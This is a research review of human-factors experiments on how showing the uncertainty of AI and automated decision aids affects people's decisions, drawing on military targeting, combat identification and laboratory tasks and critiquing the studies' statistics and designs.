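Detail on demand keeps the uncertainty hidden until the user clicks on a symbol or moves the pointer over it. This leaves room for a full explanation, such as the number of boat searches behind an estimate. However, users have to know when to look, and they may look too much. Chung and Wark's review describes an experiment in which people with more detailed information made worse decisions but believed they had done better. The experimenters suspected that, under time pressure, people had tried to gather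 everything available and had focused too little on the information that mattered.

### Icons between friend and enemy

The best-known test of degraded icons used a simulated radar screen. *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (Finger and Bisantz, 2002) first showed that people could sort, order and rank icons from five sets, each running from clearly hostile to clearly friendly through degraded or blended versions. The experiment that followed used three of the sets and asked participants to identify radar contacts as hostile or friendly. The contacts appeared as degraded icons alone, degraded icons with a printed probability, or ordinary icons with a printed probability.

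Chung and Wark conclude that adding text to an icon made performance worse, and they suggest information overload as a possible reason. Finger and Bisantz are more cautious in their own summary. They report that people who had only the degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest. Adding numbers therefore brought no benefit. The numbers repeated what the icon already showed, so participants had more to read but no more evidence.

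Later experiments do not suggest that numbers do much harm. *Displaying Uncertainty* (Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch, 2005) used a simulated stock-buying task to compare blurred and coloured icons, phrases, numbers and combinations of them. The format made little difference, but people did better when the scale had finer steps. This fits the previous section's finding that rounding forecasts to the range a word covers makes them less accurate. An icon set with only three levels of fading would lose information in the same way.

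Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, moved to a faster task, a game in which players had to decide whether to destroy objects approaching a city. Some were missiles, and others were birds or planes. Suppose an object has a 60% chance of being a bird and a 40% chance of being a missile. The displays would have drawn it as follows:

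- a solid bird, the most likely answer with no sign of doubt
- a partly transparent bird, with the transparency showing the doubt
- a partly transparent missile, with the transparency showing the probability of a missile

Another version let players switch between the three, and all versions came with or without printed probabilities. Players scored highest when they could switch, and the printed numbers had little effect. The transparent bird and the transparent missile express much the same estimate, but only the missile shows the danger. A display that fades the most likely label may hide the possibility the operator most needs to consider.

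Players who could see the probabilities, in either form, fired when objects were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles. That may be sensible when a missile would destroy a city and the other objects are birds. It would be harder to defend if the other objects were airliners, and mistaken shots in a game don't kill anyone.

Degraded icons also did badly in a simulated cockpit. In *Visualising uncertainty in aircraft cockpits*, Kolbeinsson (2013) had people read the level of uncertainty from icons while flying a simulator. Two sets of icons came from earlier research on degraded icons, and a new set changed shape and colour instead. People read the new set much more accurately and were slightly more confident. A likely reason is that a pilot can recognise a distinct shape by itself, whereas judging how degraded an icon is may require another icon for comparison. Finger and Bisantz's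 participants had an easier task because they sorted a whole set side by side rather than reading one icon in flight.

### More hostile labels in air defence

In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, Riveiro and colleagues (2014) tested a more realistic display on 22 experienced air traffic operators. In a scenario with 119 targets, the operators had a few minutes to identify air contacts from uncertain sensor data and decide which to prioritize. One group saw the usual display, while the other also saw semi-transparent circles for uncertain positions, lines whose thickness showed the accuracy of values such as altitude, and a track-quality score from 0 to 1.

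The group with the uncertainty display needed fewer attempts to settle on a contact's identity. They also gave contacts higher priorities and called more of them hostile or suspect. Chung and Wark report these results as an advantage, but leave out that the display had no significant effect on correct detections, missed threats or false alarms. It also did not change the operators' confidence, reported workload or time taken.

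Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts assume the worst when they see uncertainty and safety is at stake. If so, the display changed how the operators resolved doubt without making them better at telling threats from harmless aircraft. With only 22 people in two groups, the study could easily have missed a modest change in accuracy. Even so, a good test has to count how many of the contacts labeled hostile were harmless, because the total labeled hostile would by itself have made this display look like a success.

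### Where is the other submarine?

To stay hidden, a submarine listens for other vessels instead of sending out sound. This passive sonar gives the bearing of a noise but not its range, course or speed. A vessel 5 km away moving at 5 knots can produce the same sequence of bearings as one 10 km away moving at 10 knots on a parallel course. The submarine has to manoeuvre to tell them apart, and several algorithms may still give different answers. Waiting for better data gives the other vessel time to detect the submarine or leave the area.

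Kirschenbaum and colleagues tested two ways of showing this disagreement to officers who had to decide when they knew enough to fire a torpedo. One display listed the likely solutions in a table. The other drew possible positions and courses on the map, together with a plot of how well the full range of solutions fitted the data. Fifteen officers, all instructors at the U.S. Submarine School, worked through one scenario with each display. Seven taught subjects that required the skills for this task, such as tactics, and eight taught other subjects, such as navigation.

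The simulated torpedo hit with a probability of 0.80 when officers used the drawing and 0.62 when they used the table. The seven experts did equally well with both displays, with an overall hit rate of 0.84. The other eight officers averaged 0.54 over both displays but reached 0.75 with the drawing, close to the experts. When officers thought aloud, 27% of their remarks involved mental calculation with the drawing, compared with 31% with the table. They took an average of 582 seconds with the drawing and 695 with the table, but the times varied so much that this difference may be due to chance.

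Kirschenbaum and colleagues attribute the result to how well the display matches the problem. A spatial display suits a question about where something is, because an officer given a table has to build the picture mentally. Experts have practised this so often that they can work with either format. On this view, numbers could be better for a calculation, even on a map, and a timeline for a question about when something will happen.

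The idea is plausible, but the hit rates are weak evidence for it. Fifteen officers with two scenarios each should produce 30 runs, yet the paper reports 27 hits and 10 misses, a total of 37. A standard chi-square test on 37 runs, using the reported rates for the two displays, gives about 1.5. The paper reports 6.5, and significance at the 5% level requires 3.84. The drawing also contained more information than the table, because no table could list every possible solution, so its advantage may not have come from the format alone. There was also only one contact, and Kirschenbaum and colleagues warn that in crowded coastal waters several areas of uncertainty could overlap and clutter the screen.

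### Labels or dots on the Tactical Awareness Kit

The Tactical Awareness Kit (TAK) is map software that U.S. forces and emergency services use to share positions and reports. Its message format has fields for position error and the time when a report goes stale. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) describes an experiment that also represented uncertainty about the identity of targets that an AI had recognised.

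The researchers compared two designs for showing information about a target's possible identities. One printed the information in a label next to the target's symbol, and the other marked the symbol with a dot and showed the details only when the user moved the pointer over it. An army simulation called OneSAF moved the forces on the map, and the researchers paused the scenario at decision points to test what users understood of the situation.

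The labels gave the highest situational awareness, which is how well users understood what was on the map and what it implied. The researchers point out that labels ensured that users read every probability, since they didn't have to hover over the targets. This explanation seems likely. If a map has 40 targets and hovering over each takes a second and a half, reading them all takes a minute, and some of the estimates may have changed by then. A user in a hurry will check only the targets that already look doubtful, and may miss a symbol that looks certain but has a probability close to 50%.

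The researchers acknowledge that they had a small sample of users and tested only two designs. They report an advantage in awareness, but the experiment that Chung and Wark describe, in which some people had more detailed information, shows that feeling better informed does not guarantee a better decision. Labels also take up more space when there are more targets, so the result may not hold on a crowded map. A mixed design would be worth testing, with permanent labels for targets whose identity could change the next decision and details on demand for the rest.

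## Does showing an AI's uncertainty improve people's decisions?

The submarine and Tactical Awareness Kit experiments compared different ways of showing uncertainty. To find out whether showing it helps at all, researchers also need a group that sees only the AI's answer, and they need to count correct decisions. Marusich and colleagues, from the Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas, ran such a test online with 445 members of the public.

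### A small gain over the prediction alone

Each participant read 40 descriptions of people and made a two-way choice about each. Some predicted whether a student would pass or fail a class, while others judged credit applicants or people in census records. Each of the two possible answers was correct in half the cases, so guessing would score 50%. The AI was a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. It was right on about 88% of the census cases, 82% of the students and 76% of the credit applicants.

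About a third of the participants had no AI, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a graphic of its uncertainty. After every choice, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then learned whether they had been right.

The prediction made people much more accurate, and adding the uncertainty made them slightly more accurate still. The test statistics were 9.91 for adding the prediction and 2.36 for adding the uncertainty, which implies that the second gain was about a quarter as large as the first. The second gain had a p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if uncertainty had no effect) of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if the true effect is as big as the measured one, an exact repeat of the experiment would have only about an even chance of producing a p-value below 0.05.

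People who saw the uncertainty also gave the confidence ratings most closely related to whether they were right. They did not take significantly longer, so they had not simply traded speed for accuracy.

Marusich and colleagues then tested four formats on 600 new participants. The graphic showed either a single probability or a distribution of probabilities, drawn with either a needle or a dot plot. They expected the distribution to work better than the single probability. They also expected the distribution to work better with dots than with a needle, because the needle could show only its range, while the dots also showed its shape. The results supported neither expectation, for accuracy or for confidence, and the p-values (0.60 and 0.69) were far above the significance threshold. All 600 participants saw uncertainty in some form, so this experiment did not retest whether showing it helps.

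Very few people did better than the AI on the cases they saw, and the rest would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction. Two of the 150 people shown predictions alone beat the AI (1.3%), compared with seven of the 148 who were also shown uncertainty (4.7%), a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 600 people in the format experiment, the share ranged from 4.7% to 7.3%.

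The quality of the uncertainty estimates is another limit. Marusich and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies of each case, ran the random forest on every copy and took a 95% range of the resulting probabilities. They then checked these estimates against the true answers, and they say that using the method without those answers would be "reckless and naive". An operator's aid does not have the true answer for the case on the screen.

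The vetting was also weaker than it sounds, because it showed only that the AI's wrong predictions had worse Brier scores than its right ones. In a two-way choice, the AI is wrong when it gives the true answer less than a 50% probability, which always produces a score worse than 0.25. Wrong predictions would therefore score worse almost automatically, even if the model were badly calibrated. The experiment doesn't show how good an estimate must be before it helps, or whether a poor one does harm.

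### What the person has to add

The participants had the same information as the AI, which Marusich and colleagues think is why so few of them beat it. Suppose a calibrated aid classifies 100 contacts, 80 of them with 90% confidence and the other 20 with 55% confidence. It should get 72 of the first group and 11 of the second right, for a total of 83. An officer who accepts the aid's answers for the 80 and judges the other 20 alone should get a total of 82 right if they are correct on half of those 20, and 88 if they are correct on 80% of them. The officer can use the aid's uncertainty to decide when to step in, but this only helps if the officer knows something about those cases that the aid does not.

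Military staff often have extra information, like the analyst who knew how the enemy paints its vehicles. An experiment on lay people without it may therefore understate the benefit to trained operators. It may also overstate the benefit if the estimates operators get in the field are worse than the vetted ones in the experiment.

The same reasoning could explain why showing uncertainty changed people's trust but not their accuracy in some experiments. In one by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, cited in *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025), showing an AI's confidence calibrated people's trust in it but did not significantly improve their performance. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) interprets that experiment to mean that accuracy improves only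 when users know enough about the subject to complement the AI.

Their own experiment gives this some support. They asked 201 people to identify the plants and animals in 32 photographs. For each photograph, participants first picked one of six labels unaided, then saw the labels ranked by the AI and picked again. About half of them also saw a probability and a coloured bar beside each label.

| Images | Ranked labels only | Ranked labels with probabilities | AI's top label |
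|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 57% | 59% |
| Plants | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 59% | 63% | 62% |

People were right only 36% of the time without the AI, so the AI helped a great deal, and its probabilities added a modest amount. Participants rated their knowledge of animals well above their knowledge of plants, and animals were the only subject on which they did as well as the AI. Their lead was only one percentage point, which is too small to show that knowing the subject helped, and the probabilities raised accuracy more for plants than for animals.

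Knowledge had a clearer effect on confidence. Participants who knew more became less confident when they saw the probabilities, and Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues consider that drop appropriate. They suggest that people use an AI as a second opinion on subjects they know and as an expert on subjects they don't. If so, the same display could affect an experienced imagery analyst differently from an officer covering that desk for a night.

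### When the format changes the decision

The format of uncertainty information made no difference to Marusich and colleagues' participants, but it did in several experiments on wildfires. In *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Matzen, Howell and colleagues asked people to imagine living in a cabin in the woods. On each trial, participants saw the probability that a fire would reach the cabin and decided whether to stay or leave.

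Participants earned five cents for each correct decision. Leaving always cost two cents, and staying in a cabin that burned down cost ten. If p is the probability of fire, leaving earns 5p − 2 cents on average and staying earns 5(1 − p) − 10p, which is 5 − 15p. The two are equal when p is 0.35. The best policy was therefore to stay when the risk of fire was 30% or below and leave when it was 40% or above, however the display expressed that risk.

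In some trials, people saw the risk in numbers, such as "a 60 in 100 chance". In others, they saw an icon array, a grid of squares or little houses with a matching share coloured orange for fire. People were more likely to leave when they saw the grid, even though the probability was the same. Drawing houses instead of squares, or scattering the orange icons at random, could strengthen the effect. Only four of the 98 people in the two experiments used the same threshold for leaving in every format. One used the best threshold, and the other three stayed until the risk reached 50%.

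Extra caution helps people who would otherwise stay too long and hurts those who already leave too early.

Graphics do not always make people more cautious either. In an earlier version of the wildfire task, by Cheong and colleagues, people left more often, and were right more often, with numbers than with maps. Under time pressure this reversed, and they did significantly worse with the numbers. A format that works best in an unhurried test may therefore be the wrong one for operators with only seconds to decide. The two studies also tested different kinds of graphic, since people can count the icons in a grid but have to estimate a probability from a map.

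*Transparent Risks* (Matzen, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that people left less often when a map used transparency to show risk, whatever the colour. Adding bold borders reduced the effect but did not remove it. This supports the concern that a faded symbol on a tactical map will seem less important.

*Decisions in the Balance* tested 15 graphics and five text formats for uncertain wind forecasts. Participants decided whether to shut off an electrical circuit to lower wildfire risk. They based their decisions mostly on how wide the drawn uncertainty was and whether any part of it crossed the danger line. Professional grid operators were more cautious overall, but the same cues influenced them. A 95% range is wider than a 50% range for the same forecast, so a designer could probably change operators' decisions by switching from one to the other.

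These results can be reconciled with those of Marusich and colleagues. Their participants only had to choose the more likely of two answers, and a needle and a dot plot of the same estimate favour the same answer. In the wildfire tasks, people had to weigh a probability against unequal consequences. A display that makes a 35% risk feel like 45% can change that decision, but it would not change a judgement of which outcome is more likely, because both figures are below 50%. Many military decisions also involve unequal consequences, since a commander may have to act on a threat that is probably not there.

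A format can also help on one case and hurt on the next. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had 104 people answer ten customer emails by choosing from eight prepared replies that an AI had ranked. About half saw a decimal score beside each reply, and the rest saw a traffic light. The format made no significant difference on seven of the emails. On the other three it did, and two of those are informative:

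- On one email, the top two replies scored 0.50 and 0.24, which the other group saw as a yellow and a red light. With numbers, 51 of 53 people chose correctly, compared with 43 of 51 with lights.
- On another, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. Here 45 of 51 people chose correctly with lights, compared with 35 of 53 with numbers.

The AI had apparently ranked the correct reply second both times. The red light probably discouraged people from choosing the correct reply, while two yellow lights prompted them to compare the replies for themselves. Both effects come from where the designers set the boundaries between colours. The same problem arises when software converts a probability into a word.

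### Showing chance and ignorance separately

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty would be most useful if people responded to them differently. Holstein and colleagues tested whether they do in two experiments on house prices, each with 80 people. They called the two kinds "data uncertainty" and "knowledge uncertainty", explained both in tutorials and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension check.

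Participants estimated a house's price, saw the AI's price range and could then revise their estimate. Holstein and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the middle of the AI's range. For example, someone who started at $300,000, saw a range centred on $400,000 and settled on $350,000 gave the advice a weight of 0.5.

In one experiment, the AI described all its uncertainty as a single kind. People gave less weight to wider ranges, but the kind of uncertainty made no significant difference. Their reliance seemed to fall a little faster as ranges widened when the uncertainty came from the AI's lack of knowledge, but this may be chance (p = 0.08).

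Participants were right to ignore the label, because the simulated AI's error depended only on the width of its range. If the range was plus or minus 40%, its midpoint was off by 30% of the true price, whichever kind of uncertainty the AI reported. Participants also could use the information only to adjust a number. They couldn't ask for another survey of the house or call an expert, which are the kinds of choices the distinction is supposed to inform.

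In the other experiment, everyone saw a range for the total uncertainty, and half the participants also saw a separate rating for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight people gave the advice was 0.45 with the ratings and 0.48 without them, which is not a significant difference. Among those who saw the ratings, the average weight fell from 0.88 when both ratings were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. People did not respond significantly differently to the two kinds of uncertainty at any level.

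The ratings may have had one effect, since people who saw separate ratings rejected the advice completely more often when either kind of uncertainty was high. Holstein and colleagues read this as a sign that people evaluated the advice more critically, but they measured reliance, not accuracy, so people may have been rejecting useful advice.

In both experiments, people gave the advice much less weight when their own first guess fell inside the AI's range. A wider range is more likely to contain that guess, so an operator may feel that a very uncertain estimate confirms their opinion.

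Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) did find a difference between the two kinds of uncertainty in *More Than Confidence Scores*. In their experiment, 240 people predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. Both kinds reduced reliance on the AI, but randomness in the data reduced it more than gaps in the model's knowledge did. A designer who uses the label "epistemic" to warn operators that a case is beyond what the aid can handle would want the opposite effect, which is also the direction of the weak trend that Holstein and colleagues saw.

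Because the evidence is so mixed, a designer can't count on operators to work out what either label implies. A message such as "unlike anything in the training data, ask an analyst" would tell them how to respond, but none of these experiments tested one.

### More agreement without better judgment

Uncertainty displays, which are meant to warn people, can also reassure them. In *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues asked people to forecast applicants' chances of getting into graduate school and let them adopt a model's forecast. When the model's uncertainty was low, people who could see the uncertainty tended to use the model. When it was high, showing it had no significant effect on whether people adopted the forecast.

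Zhao and colleagues compared a violin plot, which showed the whole distribution, with a simple row of question marks. The question marks gave less information but worked better, bringing people's use of the model closer to its actual uncertainty.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance between reassurance and warning. In the study, 240 people used photographs and specifications to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car. Some participants also saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, some saw written explanations, and some saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations. Nobody saw a confidence figure, but a conflict between the separate verdicts could signal doubt.

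| Advice shown | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by the share of correct decisions, which rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. But people had mostly become more willing to agree with the AI. When they saw only the overall verdict, they followed correct advice 11.6 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With everything on the screen, the gap was 12.8 points, so they were hardly any better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Agreeing more often raised their scores because the AI was right 75% of the time, so always agreeing with it would have scored 75%.

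More agreement with the aid improves decisions only if the aid is accurate enough. If the AI had been right 40% of the time and people had followed and overridden its advice at the same rates as in the experiment, they would have made 53.4% of decisions correctly with the simplest display and 52.2% with the richest. If an aid's accuracy drops that far in a new theatre, a display that leads operators to follow the aid more often would make their decisions slightly worse.

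Showing people the separate verdicts affected their decisions mainly when the verdicts matched. When people saw that the photographs and the specifications supported the same conclusion, they followed correct advice 80% of the time, up from 71%, but overrode wrong advice 25% of the time, down from 37.5%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict had almost no effect.

Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its two verdicts matched. A match was therefore no evidence that the AI was correct. Both verdicts also came from one model, so people may have counted a single opinion twice, much as fusion software does when two reports share a source. However, this design made the conflict signal less useful than it might be in a real system, where conflict might well predict errors. Operators could also learn to use the signal if they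 got feedback, which these participants did not.

People who use an AI aid may make more correct decisions because they judge its advice better or simply because they agree with it more often. A score for correct decisions can't by itself show which, and trust questionnaires are even less informative. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. The review found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices. The studies tested many kinds of help, including explanations. Seven reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative effect and six no clear effect.

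### Preferred displays and effective ones

Cassenti and Kaplan propose that an AI should express uncertainty in the way its users prefer. If people could tell which format they understand best, letting them choose would be a simple way to give each operator the right one.

In *The Lure of Beauty*, Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023) gave 160 students at the University of Granada figures on the benefits and side effects of three painkillers, either as graphs or as numbers. Half the students received a randomly assigned format, and the other half chose one after seeing a short example of each.

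Of the students who could choose a format, 62.5% chose graphs, but they were no better at reading graphs than those who chose numbers. Choosing did not improve overall knowledge or understanding of the main points, such as which drug caused side effects least often, though it slightly improved knowledge of the exact figures. Students who had chosen their format found it more attractive, and Gaissmaier and colleagues conclude that people choose a format largely because they find it attractive.

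The participants were students answering questions about medicines they did not need. An operator who has used two displays for months may be better able to judge which one works. Earlier studies that compared preference with understanding gave mixed results, and some found that people did better with the format they liked. Still, the experiment is direct evidence against relying on first impressions, which are what a survey at a product demonstration would collect.

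Other evidence supports this, including the preference for colour saturation on maps. In two of the *Decisions in the Balance* experiments, people could select or combine displays, but the width of the drawn uncertainty still influenced their decisions. Markus and colleagues describe research on "cognitive forcing", which slows users down so that they think about each recommendation. It reduced overreliance, but people found it more demanding and did not enjoy it, so developers who went by preference would probably have dropped it.

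Operators' preferences still matter, because operators may ignore or switch off a display they dislike, and experiments that last less than an hour would not detect this. Preference is also a reasonable way to choose between formats that perform equally well, as the four tested by Marusich and colleagues did. But someone has to measure performance first, on decisions with the same consequences and time limits as those the operators face.

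## How do soldiers, operators and analysts use uncertainty information in studies?

Military researchers have tested imperfect aids on harder decisions than most laboratory studies use, most often whether to shoot. Many of their experiments involve combat identification aids, which help a soldier tell whether a person or vehicle is friendly. These aids are a good test of how people use uncertainty because one of their two answers is much more reliable than the other.

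### Why "friend" is more reliable than no reply

A typical aid sends a coded signal from the soldier's rifle, and a tag worn by friendly troops answers it. Shephard Media's *Cubic DCID-TALON completes assessment* describes a rifle sight that flashes "FRIEND" when a tag returns the laser signal with the right code and shows "?" when the target has no tag. An enemy could trigger "FRIEND" only by capturing or copying a tag. If no reply comes, the target could be an enemy, a civilian, an ally whose army uses other equipment, or a friend whose tag is broken or covered in mud.

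The chance that "?" means a friend depends on the tags and on who is nearby. For example, a soldier might check 100 figures when no enemy has a tag.

| Friends / enemies / civilians | Friends' tags that answer | "FRIEND" replies that are right | "?" results that are friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 90% | 45 of 45 | 5 of 55 (9%) |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 60% | 30 of 30 | 20 of 70 (29%) |
| 90 / 6 / 4 | 90% | 81 of 81 | 9 of 19 (47%) |

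The manufacturer can measure how often the tags respond, but the mix of people changes from street to street, so the aid can't have one fixed reliability figure for "?". A soldier who treats "?" as "enemy" will be most dangerous in areas with the most friendly forces.

### Stating how reliable the aid is

To see what people do with such an aid, researchers separate two things that a simple error count mixes up. Sensitivity is how well someone tells enemies from friends. Response bias is how ready they are to shoot at all. Both come from the share of enemies a person shoots at (hits) and the share of friends (false alarms), after a function z converts each share to a position on a bell curve:

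- sensitivity = z(hits) − z(false alarms)
- response bias = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A soldier who shoots at 90% of enemies and 10% of friends has a sensitivity of 2.6 and a bias of 0. One who shoots at 98% of enemies and 30% of friends has the same sensitivity but a bias of −0.76. Both soldiers tell enemies from friends equally well, but the second is more willing to shoot.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 university students shoot at simulated targets with an aid whose reliability varied. The half who were told the reliability level in advance adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately when that level changed. Students' reliance on the aid was related to how much they trusted its replies, but those who believed it was more reliable did not necessarily rely on it more. Bryant (2009), in *Combat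 Identification (15au)*, a summary of the Canadian research programme behind this work, similarly concludes that people's trust in an aid guides their use of it, even when that trust is poorly calibrated.

A briefing beforehand is easy to forget, and it can't cover reliability that changes from target to target. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) therefore put the reliability on the aid's display. They compared a pie chart with a mesh that became more broken up as reliability fell, and showed each either together with the target's identity or separately from it. People relied on the aid more appropriately when identity and reliability appeared together, and they told targets apart better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a second experiment, which used brief views of still scenes, the mesh helped only at lower reliability levels. Degraded graphics did worse in the cockpit simulator,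 where pilots read distinct shapes more accurately.

### Alerts and silences

Telling people how reliable an aid was did not improve their detection of mines in one study. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 people to find mines in sonar images of the seabed. The participants were recruited at a Canadian university and were mostly about 20 years old. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It was right on 83% of images throughout, but at one setting it gave more false alarms and missed fewer mines. Half the participants were told the false-alarm rate before each set of images.

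Counting the aid's answers over 100 images, half of them with a mine, shows why "83% reliable" would not have been enough information.

| Setting | Rectangles that marked a mine | Unmarked images with no mine |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 39 of 45 (87%) | 44 of 55 (80%) |
| More false alarms | 45 of 57 (79%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |

An operator should give more weight to a rectangle at the first setting and to an unmarked image at the second. The informed participants trusted the aid more, and their readiness to report a mine stayed about the same at both settings. The uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms. Neither group was better at finding mines. Participants averaged 81% and 82% correct at the two settings, compared with 84% in a later set of images without the aid.

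The script may have contributed to this, because it gave the false-alarm rates as 12% and 24% "of the trials" when they were shares of the images without a mine. Anyone who took the wording literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as they should have.

Operators would also need to interpret these rates differently at sea, where most images contain no mine. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, about 6% of the rectangles would be right at the first setting and 4% at the second. Navies accept many false alarms because a missed mine can sink a ship, so an operator needs to know that a rectangle marks a place to check rather than a probable mine.

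False alarms can do more harm than misses even when both are equally common. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) had 140 students and online workers look for tanks in pictures of grassland. Icons marked the tanks with 25% to 100% reliability. The errors were unmarked tanks for some participants and icons over houses for others. The false icons hurt performance more, probably because they drew people's eyes to the wrong places. Errors also did more damage when the vehicles were far away. People's ratings of trust and workload changed much less than their performance did, so a unit that judged such a system by asking its soldiers could overlook much of the harm.

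### Friendly fire with an aid that is wrong or late

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) provides the clearest evidence that an aid's reliability matters to soldiers. Twelve military police soldiers fired live rounds while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their rifles carried an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Both the aid's reliability and the goggles affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot at, but reliability had the stronger effect (a test statistic of 38.5, compared with 8.2 for the goggles). The two also interacted, so the effect of poor vision depended on how reliable the aid was.

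Neither factor significantly changed how many threats the soldiers missed, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group of 12. Using the aid did not noticeably slow them down. The study tested the effects of unreliability but did not test whether displaying that unreliability would have saved any of the friendly targets.

An aid can also be accurate but out of date. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested two aids in a simulated battle. One was a rifle-mounted device with a blue light that came on only for a friend. The other was a hand-held map of friendly positions. Each of 24 people tried both, and with either aid they shot at more enemies and fewer friends than with no aid.

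Bryant and Smith then delayed the map by ten seconds. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time, so the map would show empty ground where a friend now stood. Participants shot at significantly more friends, whether or not they knew about the delay. They also became strongly inclined to shoot, which suggests that they assumed anyone missing from the map was an enemy.

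The warning about the map was correct but general. To use it, participants had to work out within seconds, for each figure, where every friend might have moved. A map that drew a circle around each friend's last known position would have spared them this work. Such a map seems promising, but the experiment did not test it.

In an earlier study, *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) made the targets themselves more ambiguous by varying their uniforms, equipment and behaviour. Participants remained equally good at telling the sides apart, but they became slightly more willing to shoot when some enemies looked unusual, and much less willing when some friends did. The air-defence display also changed how people decided when in doubt, leading experienced operators to call more contacts hostile without making them more accurate.

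### Soldiers with a threat estimate in view

Gardony and colleagues tested their headset display on 36 active-duty U.S. soldiers and analysed data from 29 of them. In virtual reality, a figure walked towards the soldier in camouflage that blended a friendly pattern with an enemy one. The soldier had to decide which side the figure was on while also watching nearby windows for civilians. A box surrounded the figure in all three conditions. In two of them, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed an AI's estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy. The estimate changed up to ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

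The estimates had little effect on the overall number of errors. Soldiers misjudged 48% of the figures whose camouflage blended patterns almost evenly and 27% of those in an unmixed pattern. They also misjudged 40% of the figures that started far away and 30% of those that started near.

The display did seem to change which mistakes soldiers made. With only the box, they were cautious about calling a figure in an unmixed pattern an enemy. When such a figure started far away, 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" answers. With the dots, the shares were 33% and 37%, so the extra caution had almost disappeared.

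Gardony and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the AI when a target is hard to see. That trust is reasonable when the AI can see better than the soldier, but in this simulation its estimates were least accurate for distant figures. If the interpretation is right, soldiers relied on the AI most when it was least accurate, and gave up the kind of caution that prevents friendly fire. The ranges around these percentages are wide (6% to 34% for the box and 20% to 47% for the dots), so a larger study is needed to confirm the change.

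### Which doubts concern soldiers

Raglin and colleagues surveyed 26 soldiers at Fort Irwin in California, who read two scenarios and ranked four sources of uncertainty by how much each concerned them. The soldiers made no decisions about targets. For a supply convoy facing few threats, 13 ranked the information itself as most concerning, nine the network, three the visualisation and one the devices. For a harder mission, defending a valley of farming villages against a militia, soldiers most often ranked information second, and they disagreed more about where to rank the network.

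Raglin and colleagues give the general order of concern as information, devices, networks and visualisation. The convoy scenario does not fit this order well, since nine soldiers put the network first and only one chose devices. The categories also overlap, because a soldier usually notices a network failure as missing information. Soldiers' concerns seem to change with the mission, which is a reason not to give each kind of uncertainty a fixed weight in a decision aid. The low rank for visualisation does not show that displays matter little, because a soldier can see that a report is missing but is less likely to notice that a misleading symbol has caused a mistake.

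### Robots that show their plans, reasons and doubts

Some aids propose actions or carry them out, so an operator needs to judge a plan as well as a label. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out three levels of information that a robot or software agent could show its operator:

1. its current state, goals and proposed actions
2. its reasons, including the constraints it took into account
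3. the outcomes it predicts, their likelihood and the uncertainty of the prediction

The levels need not build on one another. An operator in a hurry might manage with just the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasons. Chen and colleagues also stress that more openness should not always raise trust. Information that shows an agent is unreliable ought to lower trust in it.

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the scheme to a small robot vehicle that accompanies infantry. They divided 45 college students into groups that saw the robot's status, its status and reasons, or its status, reasons, predictions and uncertainty. Trust rose over the session only in the group that saw status and reasons without predictions and uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in workload or in how well they understood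 what the robot was doing.

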